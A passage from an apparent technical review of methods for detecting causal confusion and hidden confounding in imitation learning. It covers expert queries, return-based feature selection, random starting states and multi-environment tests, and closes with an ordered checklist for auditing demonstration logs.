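The test also assumes that there are no hidden variables. In the hill driver's log, speed still predicts braking once we know the last action, because after braking, the driver brakes again 60% of the time at low speed and 90% of the time at high speed. The test would therefore classify speed as a cause of this driver's action, although the driver ignores speed.

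### Asking the expert

De Haan and colleagues concluded that the learner has to intervene, and proposed two algorithms. In both, each subset of the features gives a candidate policy. In the expert-query algorithm, the researchers

1. run a mixture of the candidates and collect the states it visits,
2. select the states where the candidates disagree most about the action,
3. ask the expert what it would do in those states, and
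4. use linear regression to find which features make a candidate agree with the expert.

Selecting for disagreement keeps the number of expert queries low. On MountainCar, the algorithm found the true causes, and one comparison used only 20 queries. On the Atari games, expert queries were ineffective. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

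They describe a query as an intervention on the state. But the states come from running a policy, so what the learner actually sets is the earlier actions. The answers estimate

P(aₜ | do(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), s₁, …, sₜ)

which is the expert's response to a situation that the learner's own actions produced. For a Markov expert with no hidden causes, this equals P(aₜ | do(sₜ)). The method assumes that the expert is available and that its answer to a question matches what it would do when in control. If the expert uses history, it also has to see the run that led to the state.

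For the hill driver, it matters whether we set the actions or the state. Suppose a policy brakes, the car becomes slow, and we ask the hill driver what to do. The slow car is still evidence of a level road, so the driver brakes with probability 0.60, as in the log. We would never detect the confounding with these queries, but it wouldn't harm a cloned policy either if the policy's own actions affected the speed in the same way.

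To detect the hill, an experimenter has to set the speed directly. If the experimenter slows the car 50 times, each time after the driver has not braked, we would expect the habit driver to brake about 5 times and the hill driver about 17. The hidden cause also has to vary as it did in the recordings. In a simulator with only level roads, the hill driver would also brake about 5 times, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that there was no hidden cause.

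### Comparing the returns of candidate policies

The other algorithm needs no expert, because it scores each candidate subset of features by the total reward in an episode, called the return. After each episode, it uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the return, and it is then more likely to try subsets with higher estimated returns. One comparison on MountainCar used 30 episodes.

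For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues trained a network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numerical features. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, too many to try, so their algorithm scored each feature separately. In Pong and UpNDown, the algorithm matched a policy that used the same compression but never saw the symbol for the past action.

This method estimates E[R | do(π)], the expected return R if someone puts policy π in control. It measures the policy's effect on the task, not the expert's response to a state. A higher return without the last action shows that this input harmed the policy, but the reason could be limited data or an unsuitable network. The method therefore helps to choose inputs but doesn't show whether confounding is present.

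It also assumes that failed runs are acceptable, that the features' contributions to the return are roughly additive, and that no feature mixes a cause with a nuisance variable. De Haan and colleagues tested the last assumption by rotating MountainCar's three features so that each became a mix of all three. The score fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

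### Choosing where the expert starts

Pfrommer and colleagues use a weaker intervention that requires neither expert queries nor rewards. They place the system in a randomly chosen starting state, let the expert act from there, and repeat this many times. They then check each observed feature for two associations:

- between some part of the starting state and the feature's first value, and
- between the same part of the starting state and one of the expert's next few actions.

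If no part of the starting state has both associations, they hide the feature from the policy. This test works best at the beginning of a run, because later states and actions share a long past that makes almost everything correlated. At the start, the only common cause is whatever set up the run, and choosing the starting state at random removes that cause's influence on the state.

The method uses P(o₁ | do(s₁)) and P(aₜ | do(s₁)), which describe how the starting state s₁ affects the feature's first value o₁ and the action aₜ. Neither is the effect of the feature on the action. The starting state could affect both the feature and the action even when the expert ignores the feature, so the method can leave a misleading feature in place.

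Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited runs, the method almost surely never hides a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes faithfulness and a causal graph that is the same at every step. It also assumes that the expert reacts within a fixed number of steps and uses only features that reflect the underlying state. The guarantee doesn't cover features that are useful only as stand-ins for what the expert uses. For example, if a driver tends to stay on the same pedal, the method could hide the dashboard lamp, although a policy that isn't given the last action needs the lamp in its place.

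The method was tested on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. Each image included a marker showing the expert's last action. Hiding the features the method selected produced a much better policy than plain cloning did. This policy performed almost as well as one for which the marker had been covered by hand, though a gap remained on the reaching task, probably because the image compression had not fully separated the marker from useful features.

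Random starts also allow a direct test of the interventional criterion. An analyst can compare how often the expert takes each first action when the state was set randomly and when the same state arose in the usual way. If the rates differ, P(a₁ | do(s₁)) and P(a₁ | s₁) differ, so something confounds the state and the action. But this tests only the first decision, when there is no history yet.

### Comparing data from several environments

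Pearl's argument does not rule out tests that add a causal assumption to the data. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2023) proposes one for records from several sources, such as different hospitals.

Suppose some hospitals prescribe a drug readily and others rarely. Where doctors prescribe it rarely, only the sickest patients receive it, so treated patients recover less often there than elsewhere. If the records omit severity, knowing that another patient at the same hospital received the drug helps predict whether a treated patient recovers. This information doesn't help if the records include severity and nothing else is hidden. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, under their assumptions, such information improves the prediction if and only if there is hidden confounding.

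The central assumption is that causal mechanisms vary independently. Knowing a hospital's prescribing habits must not help predict how well the drug works there or how ill its patients are. The hospitals must also share one causal graph, and the probabilities must be faithful to it.

*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) presents a more powerful version. The test fits one model that predicts treatment and another that predicts the outcome in each environment, then checks whether the coefficients of the two models vary together across environments. If they do, there is hidden confounding, the mechanisms were not independent, or one of the models has the wrong form. The test can detect a hidden confounder only if the confounder's distribution or the way people receive treatment differs between environments.

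They tested this version on simulated data and on records of American twin births from 1989 to 1991. For the twin data, they used the state of birth as the environment and generated the treatments and outcomes themselves. The test detected hidden confounders more often than two alternative methods did. When all five confounders were among the recorded variables, it wrongly reported hidden confounding less than 5% of the time.

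For demonstrations, the environments could be different cars or cities, with the current state as the treatment and the expert's action as the outcome. The assumption of independent mechanisms may not hold, because a driver's earlier actions help produce the current state. Cautious drivers reach lower speeds and also respond to speed differently, so the models of state and action could vary together even without a hidden confounder. Including the previous state and action in both models would help, because the state model would then mainly describe how the car responds. It would not help if cautious drivers also chose slower cars.

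Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, test for hidden confounding by comparing an observational study with a randomised trial. They calculate the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people in each dataset, then resample the data to judge whether the two results differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, this suggests hidden confounding in the observational study, provided the treatment has the same effect in both populations.

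In imitation learning, the counterpart of the trial would be a set of expert responses to randomly chosen states. Comparing the full action probabilities would be better than comparing a single difference. In VanderWeele and Shpitser's example, both observed rates were too high by 0.1, so comparing only the differences would miss the error.

None of these three papers applies its test to imitation data. Their experiments use simulated data or real records with simulated treatments or outcomes.

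### An order of checks for a log of demonstrations

Someone who already has a log can start with the cheapest checks and move to experiments only if the answer still matters.

1. Find out what the expert could perceive and remember. If the expert was a program, its list of inputs may settle the question without any statistics. For a human, ask about sounds, instructions and anything outside the camera's view.
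2. Draw the graph, including plausible hidden causes, and list the backdoor paths that the policy's inputs leave open. Remove any input that the expert's action could have changed.
3. Count the moments at which closely correlated inputs disagree, such as a red light with the throttle still pressed. If there are few or none, the log can't show which input the expert follows, whether or not there is confounding.
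4. Test the independences that the graph implies. If the last action still predicts the next one given the full state, the expert isn't Markov, the recorded state is incomplete, or a cause is hidden. If a feature follows exactly from the past, don't conclude from its lack of extra information that the expert ignores it.
5. If the log covers several cars, sites or drivers, run a multi-environment test and treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further.
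6. If the expert is available, set some of the inputs directly and compare the responses with the recorded rates for the same inputs. Choose cases for which the competing graphs imply clearly different rates, like the 0.10 and 0.34 for the habit and hill drivers. Also query the expert on states that the policy reaches by itself, since those answers bear more directly on how it will perform.
7. If no experiment is possible, carry out a sensitivity analysis, which works out how far the results would move if a hidden cause of a given strength existed. An unrecorded slope as influential as the one in the hill example would change one braking rate from 0.10 to 0.34. The engineer then has to judge from knowledge of the road whether such a slope is plausible.
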